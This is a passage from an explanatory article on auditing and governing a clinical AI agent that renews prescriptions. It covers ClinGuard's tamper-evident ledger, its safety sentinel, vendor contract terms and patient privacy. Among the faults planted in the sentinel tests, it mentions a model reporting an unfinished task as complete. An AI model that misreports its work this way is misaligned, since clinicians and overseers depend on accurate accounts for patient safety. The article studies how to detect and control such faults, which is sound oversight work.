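Each code depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry invalidates every later code. Someone with full control of the system could still delete the newest entries, or replace both the chain of codes and the software that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the system to send its latest code to an outside witness at intervals. They also call for write-once storage and a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff.

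This kind of record could quickly narrow down the cause of the woman's high potassium. If the stored medication list matches its hash and lacks spironolactone, the drug was missing from the agent's input, and the investigator should look at how the agent retrieved the list. If the list includes spironolactone, the fault came later, in the model or the safeguards. A matching hash shows only that the data haven't changed since the decision, not that they were complete or correct.

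ClinGuard's published lists of fields include the versions of the policies, the care pathway and the sentinel, but not the version of the language model that made the proposal. This omission matters after an update. It should be easy to fix, since Wu and colleagues write that replacing the model requires regression testing and "a new recorded component version". A clinic would want the exact model ID and prompt version in every record.

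ClinGuard's procedure for changing a policy is worth copying for model updates. The system replays stored transactions under the new policy and lists every decision that changes. Someone reviews the actions that the new policy would block, and a named person must approve any that it would newly allow. ClinGuard also resets its monitoring baseline whenever the model changes. A clinic that does this should also keep the first baseline, because repeated resets could hide a slow decline over several updates.

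Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on stored hospital records and synthetic ones, but nobody has tested it in patient care. They planted five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task that the model reported as complete. The sentinel caught 91% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87% of 500 in the hospital records. It caught at least 99% of every kind except missing prerequisites. The check for missing prerequisites scored poorly because every record already lacked a required form, so it fired whether or not the researchers had planted a fault.

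The researchers derived the faults from the sentinel's own checks, so the results show that the checks work as designed but not how many real errors they would catch. In the load test, none of the 674 fully measured transactions reached approval, partly because the records lacked necessary forms, so the test didn't measure how safely ClinGuard lets an action through. The researchers used a single language model throughout and haven't tested replacing it. A randomised trial at Duke is still only planned, and three of the authors have a patent pending on the methods.

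The bench tests suggest keeping such records needn't slow an agent down. The checks and record-keeping together typically took about a tenth of a second, while a whole transaction took around 25 seconds. But ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't write to its ledger, so a clinic would need a way to handle urgent renewals by hand.

### What the contract has to secure

The vendor holds much of this evidence and the model supplier some of it. A hospital that doesn't ask for it before signing may never get it. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. They say the two sides should discuss during contracting who will be responsible for monitoring. They also want vendors to tell the people who monitor a tool about model changes that might require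 an unplanned check. Their guidance gives no deadlines, so the contract has to set them.

The contract for the renewal agent could require the vendor to forward a supplier's model retirement notice within two working days. The vendor would also announce its own changes to the prompt, tools and safeguards before release, or on the same day for emergency fixes. Every notice should give the supplier's exact model ID, not an alias. The vendor can't promise more notice than its supplier gives, but forwarding it promptly would leave clinics more of that time to respond.

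The logs should include each tool call with its options and result, the form the model wrote, and the safeguard's response. The clinics need the logs in a format they can read without the vendor's software, and they need copies if the contract ends or the company closes. For test results, the clinics should ask for every case, the limits with their dates, and the builds that failed. If the vendor refuses, the clinics could settle for the right to run their own cases on each new version before release.

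The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also suggest that data use agreements include a right to audit vendors. That right covers how the vendor handles data, so a hospital that wants to inspect test evidence should ask for that right separately.

Vendors may object that some of this is a trade secret, and Li and Plebani accept that intellectual property limits what a dossier can reveal. A model ID, a test date or a count of failures reveals almost nothing about how a product works, but a prompt is more sensitive. The vendor could give the clinics a hash of the prompt with each release, which would prove whether it had changed but not reveal how. The contract could let an independent reviewer read the prompt after a serious incident.

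### Patient privacy and retention

Some tests use invented patients, but monitoring samples and incident traces contain real patients' data, so the clinics can keep two stores. The governance file would hold versions, dates, decisions, totals and case numbers, while the full traces stay in a restricted system alongside the medical records. A reviewer with permission can use the case number to find the matching trace. ClinGuard's incident reports similarly contain hashes, version numbers and a short summary instead of full details of the patient's case.

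Removing names doesn't always hide who a patient is. Staff might easily recognise a 61-year-old woman who takes lisinopril and started spironolactone at another clinic three weeks ago. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to share only the minimum necessary data and to forbid vendors from re-identifying patients. They also recommend a business associate agreement, a privacy contract under US law, with any vendor that handles identifiable patient data. The contract should state whether the vendor may train its models on the logs. Utah's agreement bars Doctronic from selling users' data or using it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even in anonymous form.

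Public bodies have a further reason to keep patients' details out of the governance file. According to the agreement, the public may be able to obtain some of the records held by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, so Doctronic has to redact the case excerpts in its monthly reports. About three months into the pilot, the office had received two of these reports and judged them in "substantial compliance" with the agreement. Evidence held outside the company is harder for the company to alter later, but totals and redacted excerpts can't show what happened to a particular patient.

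The patient's medical record may not help either, because the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Doctronic can still keep its own logs, but a doctor who later treats the patient might have to ask the company for them.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI set no retention period, and the EU AI Act's six months for logs is only a minimum. Six months would be just long enough for the woman whose potassium problem appeared after five months, but too short for a patient whose harm came to light after a year. The clinics could keep each renewal's trace for as long as local rules require them to keep the prescription. The hash chain needs little storage. ClinGuard's took up 48 MB for 100,000 entries, so the clinics' 52,000 requests a year would need about 25 MB. The full records would take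 up far more space, but the clinics would still need to keep them because the agent's input can't be reconstructed from a hash.

Test outputs may be worth keeping longest, because once a supplier has retired a model, they become the main evidence of how it behaved. If the patients in a test were invented, there is no privacy reason to delete the outputs.

### Small hospitals

Keeping this file needn't take a small hospital much staff time. If each of two model replacements a year takes four hours to document and each of 30 smaller changes takes 15 minutes, the total is under 16 hours a year. Reading 100 cases a week to check the agent takes 260 hours a year at three minutes per case, and the hospital needs to do that whether or not it keeps a file.

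The objection is stronger when it concerns expertise. Someone has to notice that a test of 50 requests with no failures can't support a vendor's safety claim, and a small hospital may not employ anyone who would. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest using existing quality and safety teams where possible. The vendor can also write the shared part of each entry once for all its customers, and the hospital can add its own tests and approval.

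Wu and colleagues propose a shared registry from which smaller institutions could adopt ready-made policies. Each institution would still have to test those policies on its own data, because records differ between sites. Every policy also needs an owner and a review cycle. Wu and colleagues tell institutions to treat this work as an operating cost, and note that ClinGuard can record it but cannot provide the staff to do it.

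A hospital that can't manage a full file could start with one page per update, listing the exact versions, the hard-stop results, the approver, the rollback deadline and the next review date. It could also limit the agent to drafting renewals that a clinician approves. A hospital where nobody can judge the evidence when the model changes shouldn't let the agent send prescriptions on its own.
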